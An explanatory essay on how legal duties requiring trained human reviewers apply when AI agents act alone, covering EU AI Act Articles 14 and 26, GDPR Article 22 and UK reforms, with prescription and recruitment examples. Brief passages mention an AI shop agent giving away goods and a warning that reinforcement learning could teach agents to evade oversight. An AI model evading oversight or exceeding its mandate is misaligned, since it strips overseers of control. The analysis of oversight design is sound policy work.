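# Competence-based regulatory duties when AI agents act without human reviewers

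## Duties that rely on a trained person, and what agents change

A competence-based duty is a legal duty that an organisation or professional can meet only if someone with specified training, skill or a licence does or checks the work. Such duties apply in medicine, law, finance, transport and the care of dangerous machinery. Many let a machine calculate or recommend if a trained person reviews the result before anyone acts on it.

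AI agents make that arrangement harder to maintain. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task, using tools or other systems, without a person directing each step. When an agent does the whole task, the trained person may see only a fraction of the work, often after it has taken effect, or none of it. Regulators then have to decide who must be competent at what, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

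### One prescription renewal, done two ways

A patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets asks a clinic for more. In the older arrangement, software reads the patient's record, compares the dose with recent test results and recommends a renewal. A doctor opens the recommendation, looks at the kidney results and signs. The doctor is the reviewer, meaning the person who examines an AI output before it takes effect and can change or refuse it. The competence-based duty falls on the doctor. The clinic may still comply even if the software is mediocre, because the doctor is trained to catch a bad recommendation before it affects the patient.

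Suppose an agent takes the request. It asks the patient about side effects, fetches the record, checks it against the clinic's limits, sends the prescription to the pharmacy and books the next blood test, all without anyone signing anything. If a test result is out of range, the agent escalates the case to a doctor. Escalation means that the system hands a case to a qualified person when a set condition is met. Utah already has similar pilots of AI prescribing.

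The provider develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, here the clinic, uses it in its own work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that existing frameworks treat AI systems as fixed products that affect the world only through human users, and that agents break this assumption. It also finds that agents widen the gaps between what providers and deployers know. The provider of the renewal agent knows how the model behaved in testing but little about the clinic's patients, while the clinic knows its patients but cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Under the older arrangement, the doctor closed some of this gap case by case.

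The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which could include the recommendation software too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, makes a distinction that is more useful for legal duties, between autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability, which is how well it performs on tests. The two can vary independently, so a clinic can let a poor system prescribe alone.

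### What the reviewer does in law

The doctor's signature does more than prevent mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that a human might play in an automated decision, and they want regulators to be clear about which roles they intend the human to fill. Four roles matter most for competence-based duties.

A trained person's most visible job is to catch errors, such as a wrong dose or a drug that clashes with another one. A related but separate job is to exercise the judgement that a rule leaves open. A rule may allow a prescription to be renewed where it is "clinically appropriate", and somebody has to decide what that means for a frail patient who has begun to fall. Crootof and colleagues treat both jobs as forms of correction, which they call "error correction" and "situational correction". The difference matters for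 automation because a developer can test an error detector against known answers, but a question of judgement may not have a known answer.

A licensing board can also discipline the reviewer, and a patient can sue them. This accountability requires a person or firm with something to lose, whatever their skill. The reviewer also gives the affected person someone to appeal to. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand it. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held that whoever hears a case must also decide it. That rule binds public agencies, not clinics, but similar reasoning applies to clinics, because a patient gains little by appealing to a helpline that cannot change the prescription.

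Replacing one of these jobs leaves the other three undone. Even if software spots drug interactions better than any doctor, it has no licence to lose. Compulsory insurance pays an injured patient without giving them a hearing, and a complaints desk hears them only after they have taken the tablets. Conversely, a doctor who signs 500 renewals a day without reading them can still be sued but catches no errors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, lists what a reviewer needs for real control: usable information, enough time to weigh it, and both the right and the practical ability to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality, and the doctor is blamed for results they could not have prevented. Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human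 in the loop".

### Why review runs out

Suppose that a large health service's agents take 20,000 consequential actions a day and that a reviewer needs one minute for each. The number of reviewers is

actions per day × minutes per action ÷ (60 × hours in a shift).

Checking all 20,000 actions at one minute each takes 333 hours, which would occupy about 42 people for eight hours without breaks. At three minutes each, it would take 125 people. Under a competence-based duty, all of them must be qualified, which here means they must be doctors. The number of doctors needed grows in proportion to the volume of work, however cheap the agents become.

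Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the same point without numbers in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader approves each reply, the work becomes a series of single decisions again, and there was no reason to delegate it.

Checking a fraction of the actions takes far less time. A 5% sample of the 20,000 actions is 1,000 actions, or about 17 hours of review, which two people can nearly manage. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, there are 20 harmful actions a day. On average, the sample will contain one of them and the other 19 will go through unseen. On roughly 36% of days, it will contain none. Given enough days, a deployer can use sampled review to estimate how often its agent goes wrong, but this does little to protect any particular patient.

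People who review every action become less attentive over time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, warns that reviewers do worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Anthropic has tested this on Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The company then had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

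Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers worked in a test environment with no licence or project of their own at stake. Doctors might do better, but each of the 42 reviewers above would face about 480 requests a day, far beyond the point at which the testers had largely stopped noticing harmful actions. If the 5% figure held in a clinic, which nobody has shown, full review would stop one of the day's 20 harmful actions. Reviewers miss harmful actions partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. What they are asked to approve also seems to matter, since the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but 3% of the single actions.

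### From approval to no review

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements that protect people to very different degrees. In the clinic they would look like this:

- Approval before each action. A doctor signs every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- Monitoring with power to stop. A doctor or pharmacist watches the agent at work and can halt it, and renewals go out unless they do.
- Sampled review afterwards. A doctor reads a fraction of completed renewals and corrects what they find.
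- No review. Nobody qualified looks at individual renewals unless the agent escalates one or a patient complains.

Which of these an arrangement is depends on when the agent asks for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, observes that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the person is being notified and controls nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes treating an agent as more autonomous than its policy document states if the approvals are pro forma. To check this, evaluators would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice faulty proposals planted as a test and blocked from taking effect. Where the human only takes over on a handoff, the relevant measures are how long it takes them to gain competent control and what the agent does in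 the meantime.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on people monitoring AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because checking outputs misses many errors and testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions. Baum and colleagues reply, in effect, that monitoring is the part of supervision people do worst, because their attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. They add that reviewing patterns across many actions is too coarse, since some harms become visible only once they have built up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It would match the form of oversight to the action's risk and reversibility, and relax approval as an agent proves reliable. That seems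 the sensible way to divide the work for prescription renewals. A doctor might sign the first prescription for a risky drug and review only a sample of repeat prescriptions for a safe one.

### How long and how independently agents now work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need rather than the time the agent runs. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), puts the strongest models' horizon at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR publishes horizons at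 50% and 80% reliability. Even 80% would be too low for a prescriber, who would get one renewal in five wrong, so the horizon measures how large a task an agent can take on, not whether it should be left unattended.

AI models still lag in judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Within a year, though, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". This research work differs from medicine, but it suggests that software will take over the reviewer's error-catching sooner than the judgements that rules leave to the reviewer.

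People have given agents less freedom than they could use, but are giving them more. Anthropic reported in February that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73% of agent actions appeared to have a human involved somewhere, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. In August the company made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

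OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives OpenAI's November figure for tasks of two to four hours, of which agents finished 46% without human help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI companies measuring their own products, mostly on software work. A bad software change is often easy to undo, but a drug is harder to take back once it has been dispensed.

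### Where the duty can move

If nobody reviews each action, lawmakers can drop the duty of competence or attach it to something else. They have five main options for where to attach it, and most existing regimes use more than one.

| Where the duty goes | What it requires | In the renewal example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration duty | Someone competent sets, before the system runs, what it may do, with which tools and within which limits | A doctor chooses the permitted drugs, the dose limits and the test results that trigger escalation |
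| Monitoring duty | Someone competent watches the running system and intervenes, without approving each action | A pharmacist follows the stream of renewals and can halt it |
| Agent-directed duty | The AI system itself must meet a standard, whoever is legally answerable if it does not | The agent must renew as carefully as a competent prescriber would |
| Accountable person | A named human or firm answers to the regulator for what the system does | The clinic's medical director, or the provider, faces the sanction |
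| Approval of the system before use | A regulator or other body examines the system before anyone may use it | A health regulator tests the agent and clears it for certain drugs |

Baum and colleagues make the fullest case for configuration, in which the person in charge writes down rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, lets the agent work within them, then inspects the logs and revises the configuration. They see this as a way to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The person has to do more than in ordinary delegation. A senior doctor can rely on a junior doctor's training and ask whether they see why something matters. An agent has no comparable professional training, so the doctor has to spell out in advance what a colleague would have understood, or have the agent escalate whatever cannot be spelled out.

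That can fail in four ways, which Baum and colleagues call failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The clinic might forget to set a kidney limit, or set one that the system encodes wrongly. The agent might ignore a correct limit. Or the logs might show the problem for weeks while nobody reads them. Each failure suggests that a different party is at fault. Baum and colleagues would still hold whoever set the terms responsible for the outcome, regardless of fault, because that party had the chance to take precautions. This is an account of moral responsibility, so a patient who wants compensation also needs a legal rule.

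*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law journal article, proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to the people and organisations outside it whose choices shape AI products. It notes that contracts and existing tort rules often shield these organisations from responsibility for the harm. Such liability would give a provider reason to be careful, but it would not ensure that prescriptions are checked. A duty directed at the agent would set a standard for each prescription renewal, but it could be enforced only if a person or firm were answerable for it.

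Approval before use is attractive because one thorough examination could replace thousands of hurried ones. But an agent may behave differently outside the setting where it was examined. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop from an office vending machine. The first attempt went poorly, but with newer models and better controls the shop did markedly better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An examiner who had seen only the second trial at Anthropic might well have approved the system.

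None of the five gives the patient someone to appeal to unless a rule or the deployer adds one. The clinic could make a patient's objection sufficient for escalation, so that anyone who disputes a renewal or a refusal reaches a doctor. That doctor would need the power to change the prescription and enough time to read the record first.

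## The EU AI Act: a law that requires competent overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the provider of an AI system to build it so that people can oversee it, and requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it. Both duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because their providers intend them for a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control.

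Nobody has to comply with either duty yet. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed both to December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record of how well they protect people. The only sources so far are the Act's text, some draft guidance and a scholarly dispute over whether AI agents can meet the requirements at all.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(3), they can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A built-in measure might be a screen that holds certain actions until somebody approves them. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that acts alone should need stronger measures than a tool that only gives advice.

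Article 14(4) lists five abilities the overseer must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table takes them from the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and adds what each one presupposes.

| The overseer must be able to | Does this need a readable output? | Does this need time to act? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Yes, for the monitoring | Yes, to deal with an anomaly before it does harm |
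| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, since awareness helps only if there is an output to question | Yes, to question it |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Yes | Enough to read it |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, except when deciding not to use the system at all | Yes, before the output takes effect, or afterwards if someone can still undo it |
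| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Not necessarily, as an alarm may be enough | Yes |

Lawmakers seem to have had advisory systems in mind. The provision on automation bias singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Somebody has to read such a system's output before anything happens. An agent that sends emails itself skips that step unless the provider or deployer has built in a pause for human review.

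Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. The rule assumes that these people can read the system's output and have time to check it, and the ban on acting before they confirm the match secures that time. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so the exemption can cover some of the uses where a false match would do the most damage.

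Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4) sets no standard for the overseer's skill, and the Act does not name a qualification, a licence or a minimum number of training hours. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability, Bauer (2026), the head of a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can see whether a firm appointed and trained someone but not whether that person could catch a bad output. The duty in Article 26(2) applies whether or not the output is readable or the overseer has time to review it, so a deployer could appoint a well-trained overseer to a system that nobody can follow.

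The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to AI systems at every risk level. The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, quotes the legal definition of AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The duty concerns what staff know in general, so it applies even when they have no output to read or no time to act on one.

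### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 4 of the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The original wording, which Cabral (2025) quotes, required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new text, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

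Under the old wording, a firm had to do its best to reach a sufficient level of literacy. Now it has to make some effort, but the law no longer sets a level to aim at. A firm would probably comply by running a short course, even if its staff learned little from it. According to the Omnibus's recitals, strict obligations did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

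The Omnibus did not change the main oversight duties. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 14, and the Omnibus amends Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26. The overseer of a high-risk system will still be required to have the necessary competence, but the general duty to train staff has become weaker.

The amended *Article 113* delays the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III, 16 months later than before, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I, a year later. The recitals attribute the delays to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies.

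Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the Omnibus took effect, gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months would probably soon lose the exemption, although nobody has yet tested how much change counts as significant.

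### Does a person have to check each decision?

Article 14 can be read in two ways. The first is that a person must see each important output before it takes effect. The article supports this reading by requiring that the overseer be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", which is hard to do without seeing it. The second is that a competent person must be able to step in but need not look at everything. Bauer takes this view, writing that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override but does not require that human to be present.

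The two-person rule for biometric matches supports Bauer. Lawmakers explicitly required people to confirm every result, but only for one kind of system. If Article 14 already required a check of every decision, the separate rule would add much less.

Bauer also relies on the European Commission's draft guidelines, but they support his argument less than he suggests. He reads them as meaning that a high-risk system stays high-risk if its reviewer cannot overturn the output. The draft goes further by giving human involvement no effect on classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider may cite human involvement only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or merely improves work a person has already finished. This prevents firms from avoiding the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer, but it does not settle how much that reviewer has to look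 at.

The Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves. Neither set will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Even if the law requires only that overseers be able to override an agent, providers may struggle to make that possible. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, and agents often face situations nobody foresaw. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once a payment or a rejection letter has gone out. Providers also need detailed information about the agent's underlying model, but the Act does not clearly require the model's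 developer to share it.

They also find a gap on the deployer's side. A provider can satisfy Article 14 partly by specifying measures for the deployer to take, but in their view Article 26 does not clearly oblige the deployer to take them. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. Their reading may understate Article 26, which also lets deployers organise their own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures. That provision would make little sense if deployers could ignore the measures. Still, a vague instruction such as "monitor regularly" would require very little of the deployer.

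Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reach a harsher conclusion about a narrower group of systems. They say a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Drift can happen when an agent accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback, so that it no longer behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could teach an agent to evade oversight. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could set sensible limits for the agent.

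A technical standard may have more influence than the scholars, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working document in early 2026, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish it by the end of the year. The standard may leave providers considerable discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the planned guidance on accuracy offers metrics and methods but doesn't set how accurate a system must be to be sold.

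Baum and colleagues are more hopeful about the text. They match their configuration approach to four of the five abilities in Article 14(4). Logs that people can check against the agent's rules support the ability to monitor. Rules written as reasons help the overseer interpret what the agent did. Rules that people can revise, together with tripwires that call in a human, provide the abilities to override and to stop. They leave out the fifth ability, awareness of automation bias, though that bias may be just as much of a problem for someone skimming a month of clean-looking logs.

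Their proposal covers an individual person in charge of an agent. They say that extending it to institutions needs further work, though most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. They also leave open whether a deployer that writes detailed rules for an agent might be making a "substantial modification", which under Article 25 would legally make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. They judge that today's agents do not appear to meet their conditions, and they advise firms to delay deploying a system if it needs this kind of oversight but cannot support it. Their practical advice for now is therefore close to that of Nannini and colleagues.

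The European Commission has said little about any of this. In its online answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it explains that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. An agent with a high-risk purpose must therefore meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and the answer does not cover how a person should oversee a long chain of actions.

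The Act seems best read as requiring a competent person who can actually override the system. When an agent acts fast, somebody must decide in advance which actions will wait for a person and which can be undone, so the Act, though written around monitoring, in effect also imposes a duty to configure the agent.

### A recruitment agent, step by step

Suppose an employer uses an agent to fill a post, and the high-risk duties already apply. The agent searches professional networking sites for candidates and invites them to apply. It ranks 1,200 applications, sends 1,140 rejections and books 60 interviews.

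Classification is often difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Recruitment is one of the clearer cases, because Annex III lists it by name. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, tools that search for candidates or rank them are high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The agent does all three, though, and the draft treats linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so the provider could not avoid the duties by splitting the agent into modules.

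The employer might instead use a general-purpose agent. If the provider markets it for work of all kinds and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats it as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment and the employer uses the agent for it anyway, the employer can legally become the provider.

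The Act does not list the competence needed at each step, so the table's entries are inferences from Article 14(4), Article 26(2) and the risks that the draft guidelines describe.

| Step | Who must be competent, and in what | What happens if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The provider, in testing whom the search tends to miss. The employer's overseer, in judging which criteria the job really requires | Suitable people never hear of the vacancy and do not know that the agent passed them over |
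| Rank | The provider, in examining its data for bias. The overseer, in knowing what the score measures and where it goes wrong | A skewed ranking decides whose application anyone reads |
| Reject | The overseer, in assessing unusual careers and spotting unequal treatment, with authority to reinstate a candidate | The candidate accepts another job, or someone else fills the post, before anyone finds the mistake |
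| Book interviews | The overseer, in arranging the adjustments that disabled candidates need | A candidate arrives to find no sign language interpreter, though staff can usually rebook |

The lack of a reviewer matters most for rejections. At two minutes each, reading the 1,140 rejected applications would take 38 hours. The employer's staff will meet the 60 people who got interviews and will soon notice if the agent chose badly, but they will never meet the others. Without deliberate checks, the employer will mainly discover mistakes in which the agent was too generous.

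Reading single files may not reveal the problem either. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. Any one of those rejections could have looked reasonable, and someone would see the pattern only by comparing the outcomes of men and women with similar records. An experienced recruiter may be good at judging candidates but not know how to make that comparison. A competent overseer of this agent would need to know some statistics or have a colleague who does.

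An employer could have the agent hold every rejection for two days while the overseer compares results across groups and reads the unusual cases the agent escalated. Overriding the agent would then be easy, because no candidate would have received a rejection letter yet. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 14, but it would give the overseer information to review and time to act on it.

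Leaving a particular rejection unreviewed is probably not a breach in itself. The employer would breach Article 26 if it appointed nobody competent to oversee the agent or ignored the provider's instructions on monitoring. The provider would be at fault if the agent's design made effective oversight impossible. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, would normally enforce these duties, but the EU's AI Office would do so if the same company made both the agent and its underlying general-purpose model. In most cases no regulator would have examined the agent beforehand, since providers largely assess their own compliance.

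The Act does less for the rejected candidate. The employer must tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system, and candidates significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but giving an explanation does not mean reconsidering the application. Gardhouse and colleagues add that most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and some lenders and insurers, so nobody may have asked beforehand which groups the agent could harm.

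### What applies before December 2027

Until the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act does not require the employer to appoint an overseer or to have a competent person review a rejection before the agent issues it. The Act does ban some practices, including harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have also applied to agents intended to interact with people, so candidates should know when they are chatting with a machine. Article 4 still applies in its weaker form.

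Older laws offer more protection. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. Equality law covers access to employment from early in the process. The Commission's draft guidelines cite the *Feryn* case, in which the Court of Justice found discrimination in an employer's public statements about whom it would hire, even though no formal recruitment had begun. On that reasoning, an employer could be liable for a search that systematically leaves out one ethnic group. However, someone would first have to discover the exclusion, and the people left out are badly placed to do so.

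The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. As Bauer explains, it also creates duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to make presumptions. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, and the manufacturer must then show otherwise. This matters for agents because an injured person can rarely reconstruct why an agent acted as it did. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to address problems of evidence in other civil claims, but withdrew it in February 2025, and nothing has replaced it.

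The directive gives providers a financial reason to make safe products, but it does not require anyone to be competent. It applies only to products placed on the market after the December deadline, and it compensates only certain kinds of harm, chiefly death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient injured by a defective prescribing agent could claim under it, but a candidate who lost the chance of a job could not.

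Bauer expects that, until late 2027, contracts will determine whether a capable human oversees an AI system. In its contract with the provider, an employer can insist on readable logs, a way to put rejections on hold, and compensation if either fails. Job candidates are not parties to that contract and usually could not enforce it.

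## Data protection law: decisions without meaningful human involvement

A rejected job candidate may get more help from the GDPR than from the AI Act. The AI Act requires a firm to appoint a competent overseer, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR lets the firm choose whether to involve a person. If nobody with real influence takes part in a serious decision about someone, the firm needs a special legal ground for the decision and must usually offer that person human review. In 2025, the UK dropped most of the legal-ground requirement but kept the duty to offer human review.

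### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. The article describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

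A firm may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership.

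These rules apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm could try to avoid them by paying a clerk to click "approve". Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 address this by requiring more than a token gesture from a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) went further a year later. According to the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. It also warned that if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated.

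A firm with an incompetent reviewer is therefore in the same legal position as a firm with no reviewer, but the incompetence is hard to prove. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and so will a reviewer who barely pays attention. A regulator would need evidence beyond the agreement rate, such as how reviewers respond to faulty cases planted as a test.

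### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

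The CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

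Whether the ruling applies to a lender depends heavily on how the lender behaves. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of the score's influence. A lender might well fall outside the ruling if it often approves people with low scores for reasons it can document. Staff signatures would not be enough to exempt a lender if its staff sign off on whatever the score suggests.

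### How the UK loosened the rule

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
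|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions made solely by machine | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed on nearly any ordinary legal basis for using personal data |
| What "solely" means | Not defined in the article; the authorities' guidelines look for authority and competence to change the decision | No "meaningful human involvement", taking into account how far the decision rests on profiling |
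| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest with a basis in law | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest where a contract or the law also calls for the decision |
| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, a way to contest the decision, and information about the logic involved | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |

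The one exception to the UK's general permission is that firms cannot automate significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a ground that the same Act created for purposes such as preventing crime. Ministers can make regulations that define meaningful human involvement or add safeguards.

The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have reviewed it but never did. The word "meaningful" is intended to stop ordinary firms from relying on an unused opportunity in this way.

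The European Commission also proposed loosening the EU rule, in a Digital Omnibus on data law separate from the one that amended the AI Act. Its November 2025 draft would have let firms rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that a compromise text among member states in the Council appeared to have dropped the change. That text was a negotiating draft, and the existing Article 22 remained in force.

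### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The UK statute does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, so the ICO's guidance matters a good deal. On 31 March, the ICO issued draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its advertising report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

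Law firms have highlighted the draft's demanding requirements. Leiu (2026) reports in *Automated decision-making* that the draft expects a sufficiently trained person to review the decision before the organisation applies it, with the power to alter it. Slaughter and May report that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. The law firm blog Inside Privacy reports the ICO's view that designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement either, because the designer finishes before any real decision arises and so cannot influence a specific outcome.

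Baum and colleagues hope that a person who writes an agent's rules and later inspects its logs could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Under the ICO's draft, every significant decision made under that arrangement would count as solely automated. It could still be lawful in the UK, but the firm would have to provide all four safeguards. If people review only a sample of decisions, the same applies to each decision outside it.

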